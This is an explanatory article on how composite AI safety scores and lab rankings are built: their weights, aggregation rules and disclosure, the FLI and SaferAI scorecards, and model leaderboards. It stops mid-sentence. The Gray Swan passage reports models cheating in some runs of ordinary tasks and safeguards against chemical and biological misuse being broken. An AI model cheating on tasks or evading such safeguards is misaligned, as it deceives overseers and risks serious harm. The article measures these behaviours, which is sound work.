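# Should composite AI safety scores and lab rankings be trusted when their weights are not published?

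## What is a composite AI safety score, and which parts of it can be hidden?

A composite AI safety score is one number, grade or rank that an organisation makes by combining several measurements of an AI company or model. Each item the organisation measures or judges is an indicator. Most scores group their indicators into domains, each with its own sub-score. "Weights" here means scoring weights, the share of the total that each indicator or domain gets, and not the parameters of an AI model, which engineers also call weights.

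Composite scores are much older than the AI industry. International bodies use them to rank countries on competitiveness, innovation or sustainability, and the usual manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which OECD statisticians wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 such indices, and it describes an ongoing dispute over whether to build them at all. Supporters think a single summary figure captures something real and attracts press coverage, which in turn gets policymakers' attention. Opponents would stop at the list of indicators, mainly because they regard the weighting as arbitrary.

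### Scorecards for companies, leaderboards for models

A lab scorecard rates a company's safety practices and policies. One widely reported example is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points), and the French company Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

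A model leaderboard ranks AI models by their test results. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched one on 1 December 2026 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It combines five evaluations of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the firm intends it to help people choose a model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on another, which compares how models behave when they carry out tasks on their own as agents. Scorecards and leaderboards overlap a little, since four of the Institute's 37 indicators are test results for a company's models.

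Scorecards reach a broad public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) called the index a "third-party review". In Paraguay, La Nación published *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026), or "AI companies do not meet safety standards, report warns". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) ends with advice for procurement and security teams. The Future of Life Institute wants to create reputational pressure and to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. Companies pay attention too, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its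 company survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions".

Some readers take a grade for practices as a grade for safety. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opens by presenting Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, then contrasts this with a reported link between its technology and the bombing of a school in Iran. The experts had graded only evidence about testing, policies, disclosure and past incidents. The Institute's own staff make the same mistake when they write that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". eWeek was more careful, and warned that the scores do not certify how any model performs in use.

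### Seven choices behind the number

The OECD's checklist has ten steps, several of which are checks on a finished score. Seven choices fix the number itself.

A publisher must first decide what the score should measure. OECD statisticians write that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". The Future of Life Institute includes preparation for existential risk, which leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response on those topics is a matter of judgement. The choice of topics can already favour some companies over others. Mistral, which lets anyone download and adapt its models, told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open-source work like its own.

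The publisher next chooses indicators, which are often proxies for what it cannot observe. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the Institute looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks. An indicator used alone can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refused every request would top a test of refusals, so Artificial Analysis pairs the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers.

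Someone then has to measure each indicator, and the test conditions affect the result. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own service but runs open models locally, without the safety classifiers an operator might add, because it reasons that a motivated attacker would do the same. A test of how open models behave in a well-run product would be set up differently and would probably produce different results.

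A composite score also needs a rule for missing answers. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Institute's 2026 survey. Missing answers can skew an average. In the OECD's example, rich households are less likely to report their income, so the average of the reported incomes is too low. Similarly, a company with little to report might not respond. A rater can score a missing answer as zero, fill in an average or drop the item, and each choice may produce a different total.

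The results arrive as percentages, letters and yes-or-no answers, so the publisher has to put them on one scale. The makers of EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, who grade models, score every dimension from 0 to 100. Another common method is min-max scaling, which computes

(x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

and so gives the worst performer 0 and the best 1. If three models refuse 90, 92 and 94 per cent of harmful requests, min-max scaling turns those near-equal results into 0, 0.5 and 1. A gap of four points then counts for as much as a gap of eighty on some other indicator.

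The fifth choice is the weights. Gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, but it weights them by market prices. No market sets the relative value of whistleblower policies and bug bounties, so the weights in an AI safety score are value judgements, which the OECD says is essentially true of all such weights.

Equal weights are a judgement too, and they can have unequal effects. If a domain of four indicators and a domain of ten each get half of the total, spread evenly, an indicator in the smaller domain counts for 12.5 per cent and one in the larger domain for 5 per cent. How much an indicator actually moves the total is its effective weight, which readers cannot work out from the stated weights alone. Two indicators that rise and fall together act much like one indicator with double the weight, and an indicator on which every company scores the same cannot change the order, however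 heavy its stated weight.

The sixth choice is the aggregation rule, the formula that turns sub-scores into a total. The usual rule is the weighted arithmetic mean:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the sub-scores and w₁ to wₖ are their weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The weighted geometric mean multiplies instead of adding:

G = x₁^(w₁) × x₂^(w₂) × … × xₖ^(wₖ)

A strict publisher can also take the lowest sub-score, M = min(x₁, …, xₖ), and needs no weights for it.

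The rules for combining sub-scores differ in how far a strong sub-score makes up for a weak one. The arithmetic mean lets it do so at a fixed rate. If governance has three times the weight of testing, one extra point of governance cancels the loss of three points of testing. With the geometric mean, the lower the weak score is, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further loss. With the minimum, no gain elsewhere can offset a drop in the lowest score. The OECD advises against both means where an analyst holds that a gain on one goal cannot make up for a loss on another. This matters for AI safety because averaging across domains lets candid disclosure offset the lack of a plan for keeping control of a very capable system.

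If the publisher wants grades, the last step is to set the cut-offs. The Future of Life Institute uses the US grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31 points and a C+. In July 2026, OpenAI got 2.28 points and a C. A drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade, even though Anthropic had scored 0.36 points more than OpenAI in the winter edition and received the same C+.

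### An invented example

Suppose three imaginary companies have sub-scores out of 100 for testing, governance and disclosure. Alder has 90 for testing, 60 for governance and 40 for disclosure. In the same order, Birch has 60, 50 and 75, and Cedar has 55, 70 and 55.

| Rule and weights (testing/governance/disclosure) | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 63.3 | 61.7 | 60.0 | Alder |
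| Arithmetic mean, 20/60/20 per cent | 62.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | Cedar |
| Arithmetic mean, 20/20/60 per cent | 54.0 | 67.0 | 58.0 | Birch |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 60.0 | 60.8 | 59.6 | Birch |
| Lowest sub-score | 40 | 50 | 55 | Cedar |

Alder's total in the second row is 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 62. The geometric mean of its three scores is the cube root of 90 × 60 × 40, which is 60.

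The sub-scores in the table stay the same, but each company ranks first under some set of weights, and each also ranks first under one of the three rules when the weights are equal. This can happen only because no company leads on every sub-score. The sub-scores in this example are also close together, and real ones may not allow the ranking to change so easily.

The averaging rule also affects which improvements raise a company's score most. Under the arithmetic mean, one more point in either disclosure, Alder's weakest area, or testing, its strongest, adds 0.33 to its score. Under the geometric mean, the point in disclosure adds 0.50 and the point in testing adds only 0.22. If the score has a pass mark, the rule can also decide which companies pass. With a pass mark of 60, all three companies pass on the equal-weight arithmetic mean, but Cedar fails on the geometric mean.

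### What a publisher can withhold

A publisher can keep something back at almost every one of these steps, and what an outsider loses depends on the step.

- Test items and their answers. Without them nobody outside can run the tests again, or judge whether the questions were any good.
- The evidence behind expert judgements. The Future of Life Institute prints the material it gave its reviewers and the survey answers it received. Much remains secret at the source all the same, because companies control what they disclose, and the Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful.
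- Individual graders' marks. The Institute publishes averages and keeps each expert's grades confidential. An average of 2.0 can come from four reviewers who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F.
- The weights. A publisher may have a list of numbers and not show it, or there may be no list. The Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain and left the emphasis to each reviewer, so the experts may have used different weights without ever writing them down. A publisher can release a withheld list at any time. It cannot release one that never existed.
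- Rounding. The Institute gives overall scores to two decimals but domain results only as letters. On its grade scale a C+ can stand for anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7.

A publisher can disclose every weight and still leave outsiders unable to reproduce the score from scratch. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which measures capability, not safety. It gave exact weights for all nine evaluations, including 15 per cent for one set of coding tasks and 10 per cent for a set of physics questions. But 60 per cent of the index relies on private test sets or held-out answers. Anyone with the nine results can recalculate the index, but most outsiders lack the access needed to check those results.

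Secret weights can sometimes be recovered easily from published scores. Suppose the publisher of the invented ranking printed the three companies' sub-scores and their totals of 62, 57 and 64, and said that each total was a weighted arithmetic mean, but kept the weights private. Each company supplies one equation, such as 90w₁ + 60w₂ + 40w₃ = 62 for Alder. The three equations have a single solution here, so any reader could calculate that the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the publisher printed only letter grades, many different sets of weights would fit them, so the rounding would hide the weights better than just leaving them unpublished.

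A completely open score can still be a bad one. The usual checks are for reliability and validity, and the OECD ran statistical analyses for both on its own fiscal advocacy index. A score is reliable if repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. It would be unreliable if a second panel read the same evidence and gave very different grades. A score is valid if it measures what its publisher says it measures. Even if every panel agreed on the grades, a safety scorecard would not be valid if those grades mostly tracked how much each company writes down.

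## What do today's AI safety scores disclose?

As of December 2026, outsiders can follow almost the whole calculation behind one AI safety score, but only parts of the calculations behind the others. The first score comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Its researchers, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), list every weight and every mark they gave in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is open about its evidence but discloses much less about its grading. Some publishers of model leaderboards combine their test results into one number, while others report the results separately but keep the test questions private.

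### How the two main scorecards reach a total

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. These policies set out how each company will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. The team scored each framework on 65 indicators, grouped into four domains: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. In the March 2026 version, total scores range from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

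Each mark is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100. The steps are smaller at the ends because the team wanted to distinguish practices a company never mentions from those it barely mentions. A 25 means the framework covers a practice partly and thinly, and a 50 means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" gets a lower mark than a commitment such as "we will".

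Stelling and colleagues took their indicators from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos is also one of the scorecard's authors. The weights have no such outside source. Each domain counts for a quarter of the total, and the team set the weights within each domain by their own assessment of what matters most.

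These weights are nested, so a reader has to multiply them to find a single indicator's share of the total. Coverage of the risks already known from research counts for half of its group, the group for 40 per cent of its domain, and the domain for a quarter of the total, so this indicator makes up 5 per cent of the total (0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25). Another indicator measures whether a company feeds the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, into its analysis of how harm could arise. It makes up only 0.6 per cent (0.15 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.25).

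Anthropic's score for risk identification is a convenient test of whether the record is complete. For known risks, Anthropic has a 50 for coverage and a 25 for explaining what it leaves out. The two count equally, which gives 37.5. For the search for unknown risks it has 0. Its marks for risk modelling, the work of tracing how a capability could lead to harm, combine to 28.5. The three groups have weights of 40, 20 and 40 per cent, so the score is

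0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4

and SaferAI prints 26.

A few indicators follow a different rule. When a company can reach the same goal in two ways, such as running strong evaluations itself or paying outsiders to run them, it gets credit for the better of the two. A reader who knew the weights but not this rule would get some totals wrong.

The Future of Life Institute instead asks experts to grade whole domains. On 3 June 2026 it sent seven reviewers its evidence on nine companies, and they returned letter grades by domain. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total. Within a domain, reviewers could emphasise whatever they thought most critical. A reviewer who weighted a domain's indicators equally would in effect give 4.2 per cent of the total to each of the four on safety frameworks,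 and 1.7 per cent to each of the ten on information sharing. People outside the process cannot tell whether any reviewer did this.

The Future of Life Institute matched reviewers to domains by expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. Its account of the method omits how many graded each one. That number matters when grades are close, as when OpenAI lost its C+ this summer because its score fell by 0.03. If one expert switches from a C to a B, the domain score moves by 0.33 points and the total by 0.06 with three graders, compared with 0.14 and 0.02 with seven.

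The reviewers did share some guidance. Their sheets contained grading scales based on absolute standards, so a company would not earn a good grade just by beating weak rivals. The sheets also summarised Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and several US state laws. The Future of Life Institute offered these summaries as context and encouraged reviewers to rely on their own judgement. It acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts choose their emphasis and keeping them consistent.

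An older grading sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (July 2025), does give numerical weights. It follows SaferAI's scheme and lists a weight and a percentage for each item. Of the five companies graded, Meta scored highest at 33 per cent and xAI lowest at 5 per cent. For the 2026 edition, the Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own reviewers do all the scoring.

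The two publishers also treat companies without a framework differently. Stelling and colleagues score only companies that have published one, so Mistral, which promised a framework in Seoul but had not delivered it, gets no score. The Future of Life Institute picks companies mainly by how capable their models are, and links to an archived copy of the leaderboard it used, from 11 April 2026. Mistral comes last on the Institute's index. Anyone who looked only at SaferAI's ranking could miss that Cohere, at the bottom with 8 per cent, had published a framework when Mistral had not.

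The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. In early December 2026, the Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects, but no winter edition.

### What a reader can check

The evidence is the most open part of the Future of Life Institute's index. For every indicator, the Institute publishes what it covers, why it is included and what staff found on each company, with links. The company survey had 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies. Anyone with enough time could grade the nine companies from the same evidence and compare the results. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that doesn't respond risks losing marks there as well as leaving gaps elsewhere.

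The grades are harder to check. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but its scorecard gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ in that domain. The lead presumably comes from the averages behind the letters, which the Institute has not published. The grade scale in the web version of the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also leaves out the plus and minus grades, so a reader with only that page could not work out why 2.66 points make a C+.

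SaferAI's record is much more detailed. For each of the 780 marks, Stelling and colleagues quote the company's framework, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement. These entries total more than 100,000 words. A company that disagrees with a mark can point to the sentence the team misread or overlooked.

Readers cannot see how far Stelling and colleagues disagreed at first. One researcher gave the initial marks in three domains and a second did the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised until few disagreements remained. The published figure is therefore one agreed mark. To get separate grades like those the Future of Life Institute holds, SaferAI would need people to score the frameworks again, working separately.

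Because SaferAI's marks are public, a reader can also catch mistakes. In their summary table, Stelling and colleagues have OpenAI in front on risk analysis and evaluation with 28 per cent, followed by Meta with 27, and Google DeepMind on 21. In their detailed appendix the same three companies have 25, 30 and 18. The part-scores in the appendix support the second set of figures. Meta has 22 for setting a limit on acceptable risk, which counts for 35 per cent of the domain, and 34 for putting that limit into practice, which counts for the other 65:

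0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 34 = 29.8

On the detailed figures, then, Meta leads the domain and OpenAI comes second. The overall order of the twelve companies does not change.

The peer ceiling reported by Stelling and colleagues has a similar problem. It is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best mark any real company achieved on each indicator. They put it at 51 per cent overall and 28 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, but 28 is OpenAI's own score in the summary table. The best part-scores in the appendix are 23 and 48, and applying the same weights to them gives about 39. With that correction, the overall ceiling would be roughly 54. Risk analysis and evaluation would still have the lowest ceiling of the four domains, as the team found, but by a much smaller margin than the printed figures suggest.

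Neither error is serious, and a reader found both with a calculator. Nobody can check the Future of Life Institute's domain grades this way, because there are no indicator marks to add up.

Stelling and colleagues disclose some facts about their scores that matter as much as the arithmetic. They note in a footnote that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third with 24 per cent. They also name the document they read for each company. For Anthropic it was the May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. And they explain a change of scope. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all public documents, but companies publish very different amounts, and the team thought this could favour the larger ones. Without this explanation, a reader comparing the old and new scores would probably mistake a change in method for a change in the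 companies.

### Scores inside other scores

Several scores use other scores as inputs, so disclosure by one publisher may not be enough. In its domain on current harms, the Future of Life Institute uses two benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project, the TrustLLM benchmark, and a set that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety publishes on its dashboard. The Center's set alone covers resistance to misuse, appropriate refusals, honesty under pressure, ethical restraint, and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To understand a company's grade for current harms, a reader would also have to examine the choices behind each of these benchmarks.

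Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) built *HELM Safety*, one of the HELM benchmarks, from five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, including fraud, harassment and deception, and ran 24 language models on them. They wanted standard public tests because outside evaluations were often opaque. For instance, the UK's AI Safety Institute had reported results for five models without naming any of them.

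Outsiders can read the individual answers for one of the five benchmarks. On its *XSTest* page, Stanford AIMS Lab has released the responses of 81 AI models to 450 prompts, 36,450 in total. Some of the prompts only sound dangerous and others are unsafe, so the test detects excessive caution as well as harmful compliance.

With answers at this level, a researcher can ask which prompts actually separate one model from another. The Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing:

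p = σ(θ − z)

Here p is the chance of a correct response, θ is the AI model's general level on the test and z is the difficulty of the prompt. The function σ turns the difference between θ and z into a probability. On the fifth of responses that the lab set aside, the formula separated correct from incorrect ones with a score of 0.899, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The lab also lists XSTest as saturated, which usually means that the best models get nearly everything right. A saturated test cannot do much to rank those models, whatever its weight, and a reader who saw only a combined HELM score could not tell that XSTest was saturated.

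New scores can also draw on old scorecards. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who published its weights and called them judgement calls. It was last updated on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, which still uses the scorecard's list of companies' safety research and adds later papers to it. The scorecard is no longer current even though its weights are public, so a reader has to look for the date before using the ranking.

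The Institute also lists Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index among related projects. That index, which began in October 2023, measures how open companies are about their models. A high score does not mean a model is safe, although the same kind of openness also raises scores on several of the safety scorecards.

### What the model leaderboards show

Four of the five evaluations in Artificial Analysis's safety index are public. The firm developed the fifth to test whether a model keeps refusing when a user tries to get round its safeguards. The firm combines refusals and helpful answers in a "refusal-weighted mean". It says refusals count for more because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

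Readers need to know the size of that weight as well as its direction, because two scores that both favour refusals can rank the same models differently. Suppose that the mean is arithmetic, and that one model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones, while another refuses 90 per cent and answers 95 per cent. If refusals have 60 per cent of the weight, the second model scores higher, by 92.0 to 86.8. If they have 80 per cent, the first scores higher, by 92.4 to 91.0. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, which helps buyers who care mainly about refusals.

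The data company Scale AI handles the same trade-off without a weight. Its leaderboard for FORTRESS, the test behind one of the five evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index, lists two scores for each model: one for its tendency to produce harmful content and another for refusing harmless requests. Scale AI ranks the models by the first score and shows the second in brackets. This is still a choice about priorities, since over-refusal doesn't affect the order, but readers can easily see it.

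Artificial Analysis lists weights for six evaluations on the page for another of its composite scores, the Decision Index. Its Intelligence Index also has public weights, with each of four categories counting for a quarter of the total. Sebastian Raschka, who runs a gallery of AI models, notes that the average of the four category values in his gallery can still differ from the official total. One input is an Elo rating, which depends on comparisons between models and can change after the total is published. Rounding adds a little more difference. Reproducing a score exactly therefore requires the inputs as they stood on the day of publication.

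Artificial Analysis also names the companies that helped it. It developed the index's list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft and had support from more than twenty other organisations. Industry partners, some of which make AI models themselves, identified the harms that concerned them most. Readers can take this involvement into account, although it does not show that the choice of harms favours those partners.

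The front page of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has no overall score. Gray Swan, a security company, runs 17 benchmarks and has published 78 reports, one for each model release it measured. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has break rates of 5.7 per cent on safeguards against chemical misuse and 6.2 per cent on those against biological misuse, and it cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs on ordinary tasks. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are 1.4, 2.9 and 0.8 per cent. Lower is better on all three measures, so no weighting of them could put the Google model ahead.

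Anyone who tried to turn the tracker into a single ranking would run into missing results. Gray Swan has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Its cheating test covers 20 models, and each of the two misuse tests covers 54. A plain average of each model's available results would compare models on different sets of tests. The cheating rate is itself a mean over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheats constantly in one scenario and never in the others could get the same rate as one that cheats occasionally in all of them.

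Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. It lets anyone reuse its charts and the data behind them, and keeps a public log of changes. An outsider can therefore reanalyze the results but can't inspect the test items.

Some publishers state their weights in a single sentence. EuroSafeAI says it weights its dimensions equally, and refers readers to peer-reviewed papers for its methods and datasets. Judging by their titles, those papers cover political bias, the falsification of history, socially harmful requests and support for limits on human rights. EuroSafeAI's grade measures very different things from Gray Swan's safeguard tests, and a company choosing a model for a chemistry laboratory would learn little from the grade.

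The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates AI models for corporate buyers through a service called RiskRubric. When it launched the service, it offered report cards for download and promised detailed test logs "in the coming months". The logs would let a buyer's own staff see which tests led to the verdict on a report card. Part of the rating is reputation, which is based on a model's history and improvement over time, so two models with the same test results today could get different ratings.

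The Cloud Security Alliance later announced a second version of RiskRubric, planned for the third quarter of 2026, with a new scoring model and scanners from Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. It will also rate AI agents. Like a panel of human graders, the scanners may give a model different results. A single rating would conceal those differences, so a buyer would want to see each scanner's result and the rule for combining them.

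### Margins of error

Each of these scores would change somewhat if someone repeated the work. Neither of the two main scorecards includes a margin of error for its totals, although both publishers discuss their scorecards' limitations.

Because SaferAI publishes its marks, readers can roughly estimate how much a ranking depends on a single mark. In the summary table of Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point. Anthropic's mark of 50 for covering known risks counts for 5 per cent of its total, so a stricter reader who gave it 25 would lower the total by 1.25 points, enough to remove the lead. The team warns that the line between a 25 and a 50 is not always sharp. Anthropic's ten-point lead over G42, in third place, is much more secure, because a reader would have to dispute many marks in the same direction to close it.

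Readers cannot make such an estimate for the Future of Life Institute's index without the individual grades. The Institute could let them do so without naming the graders by publishing the highest and lowest grade each company received in each domain.

Gray Swan reports 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million attempts in its public contests, or 2.8 per cent. The uncertainty in that rate is larger than the standard error of about 0.007 percentage points that independent attempts would give, because 4,508 people made the attempts and one person's attempts are likely to resemble each other. Small gaps between models on the cheating test are also uncertain, because it has only 25 scenarios. A handful of different scenarios might reverse the order of GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 per cent.

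The table compares the two main scorecards with the two newest leaderboards. Grader-level marks are the separate grades that each person or automated judge gave, and a dash means the status is unconfirmed.

| Is it public? | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI | Artificial Analysis (safety index) | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes between domains (equal); none fixed within them | Yes | Direction only confirmed: refusals count for more | No overall score to weight |
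| Indicator scores | No, domain letters only | Yes, all 780 | Refusal rates | Yes, by model and benchmark |
| Evidence | Yes, including survey answers | Yes, with quotations and reasons | — | Chart data |
| Grader-level marks | No | No, one agreed mark each | — | — |
| Test items | Depends on the benchmark | Yes, indicators and checklists | Four of the five evaluations are public | No |
| Uncertainty | No margins on totals | No margins on totals | — | — |

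## When do weights change a ranking, and when do they not?

Hidden weights can affect which of two companies ranks higher only if each beats the other on some sub-score. Even then, the order often stays the same under different weights, because companies and models that do well on one measure tend to do well on others. An outsider who has the sub-scores can therefore work out how much the ranking could depend on the missing weights. Weights without sub-scores are much less useful, because a component's stated weight can be far from its real influence.

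### Dominance

Company A dominates company B if every one of A's sub-scores is at least as high as B's and at least one is higher. Under a weighted arithmetic mean, A's lead over B is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

where a and b are the two companies' sub-scores. None of the weights is negative, and under dominance none of the brackets is either, so the sum can't fall below zero. The worst A can get is a tie, if all the weight lies on measures where the two are equal. The geometric mean and the lowest sub-score can't put B ahead either, because neither ever falls when a sub-score rises.

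*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted a new handgun bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the candidates on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally, and the city adopted a bullet that had more stopping power and caused less injury than the old one. The weights could affect the choice less than the disagreement suggests, because any weighting would have picked one of only eight bullets. Each of the others was dominated, meaning that some other bullet was at least as good on all three ratings and better on at least one.

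Dominance also explains why one AI ranking is very stable. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven AI models run a simulated online clothes shop. Business results count for 70 per cent of the total score, reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) for 20 per cent, and continuity (the share of time periods in which the model attended to the shop) for 10 per cent. The paper tried three sets of weights, and the top four models and the last one kept their places.

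The component averages show that those five places would hold under any weights, apart from ties. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats Claude Opus 4.8 on both business and reliability, Opus beats Claude Fable 5 on both, Fable beats Qwen3.8-Max on both, and Qwen beats everything below it on both. Muse Spark 1.2 has the lowest score on both. All seven have full marks for continuity. Of the 21 pairs, only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol could swap places if the weights changed. Gemini leads by 0.042 on business and trails by 0.080 on reliability, so it ranks higher whenever business has more than about 1.9 times the weight of reliability.

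The benchmark's ranking of human experts above DeepSeek is easier to reverse. The experts scored 0.708 overall and DeepSeek 0.700, but DeepSeek did slightly better on business (0.614 against 0.599) and much worse on reliability (0.852 against 0.944). If ten percentage points of weight moved from reliability to business, DeepSeek would lead by 0.676 to 0.674. The choice of which human attempts to count matters more than the weights here. The human score includes a few second attempts, and it falls to 0.656, below DeepSeek's 0.700, if the earliest completed attempts are used instead.

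Dominance means that other weights would not change a ranking, but a different test still could. Muse Spark rose from last place to fifth on a year-long version of the shop task, which was run with different software around the models. Dominance also applies only to the sub-scores a reader can see. If those are themselves weighted averages, as domain scores usually are, different weights inside the domains could still reverse the order.

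Dominance is more common when sub-scores are positively correlated. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If six sub-scores were unrelated to each other and had no ties, one company would dominate the other in 1 pair out of 32 (2 × ½⁶). If every two sub-scores had a correlation of 0.5 and followed bell curves, one company would dominate in 2 pairs out of 7. Correlation also limits how much weights can change a ranking when neither company dominates.

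### Sub-scores that rise and fall together

Suppose there are k sub-scores, each standardised, meaning rescaled to the same average and the same spread. Every two of them have the same correlation r. One publisher combines them with weights w and another with weights v, and each set adds up to 1. The correlation between the two publishers' totals is then

[(1 − r)Σwv + r] ÷ √{[(1 − r)Σw² + r] × [(1 − r)Σv² + r]}

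Here Σwv is the sum of the products of the two weights on each sub-score. The numerator is the covariance of the two totals, which measures how much they vary together. Each sub-score has a correlation of 1 with itself and r with any other, so products of weights on the same sub-score count in full and all other products are multiplied by r. The denominator applies the same arithmetic to each total on its own.

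Take six sub-scores. The first publisher weights them equally and the second puts 50 per cent on one and 10 per cent on each of the others, which is a big disagreement. Then Σwv is 1/6, Σw² is 1/6 and Σv² is 0.30. At r = 0.8 the formula gives

0.833 ÷ √(0.833 × 0.860) = 0.98

and at r = 0 it gives 0.167 ÷ √(0.167 × 0.300) = 0.75. The table adds what this means for the order, assuming bell-shaped scores and nine companies, which make 36 pairs.

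| Correlation between sub-scores | Correlation between the two totals | Share of pairs that swap | Expected swaps among nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 23% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 10% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6% | 2 |

*Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (Wilks, 1938) proved a general result of this kind. As *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) restates it, virtually any weighting gives the same prediction once there are enough components that correlate with each other. This follows from the formula because, with many components and no very large weight, the three sums shrink towards zero, leaving r ÷ √(r × r), which is 1. For example, if r is 0.3, the total from equal weights and the total from giving half the components three times the weight of the other half correlate at 0.94 with two components and 0.99 with 36.

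Wainer also estimated how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using equal weights instead of the best ones. For k unrelated predictors whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, he put the expected loss at under k/96 of the variance in the outcome. His integral leaves out a factor of two, so the figure should be k/48, which is still small at about 6 per cent with three predictors. He required that every component point in the right direction and that the components correlate positively.

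Dawes reports experiments in which he and a colleague drew 10,000 random sets of weights for each of five sets of real predictions, fixing only whether each component raised or lowered the score. One set concerned the first-year grades of 90 graduate students. Human judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while random weights averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, and the best possible weights, fitted to the actual grades, reached 0.69.

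Dawes could check every set of weights against the grades the students eventually got, but AI safety scorecards have no agreed outcome to check against yet. When a scorecard's components are highly correlated, different weights will give similar totals, but those totals could all be similarly wrong.

A high correlation between totals also hides changes that readers care about. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on their preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, includes an extreme test that gives two of its six categories 30 per cent of the weight each and the other four 10 per cent each. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the original, yet ten jurisdictions moved to a different tier. This may be partly because a shift that raises or lowers all scores together leaves a rank correlation unchanged but can move jurisdictions across fixed cut-offs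 between tiers. Changing weights by five percentage points moved at most two jurisdictions. Reporting only the correlation would make the extreme test look almost as harmless as these smaller changes.

### Stated weights and effective weights

Imagine a publisher who announces that testing and governance each count for half. The testing scores have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 20 points. The governance scores have one of 5, because most companies have similar policies on paper, and the two sets are uncorrelated. Each component's share of the variance in the total is

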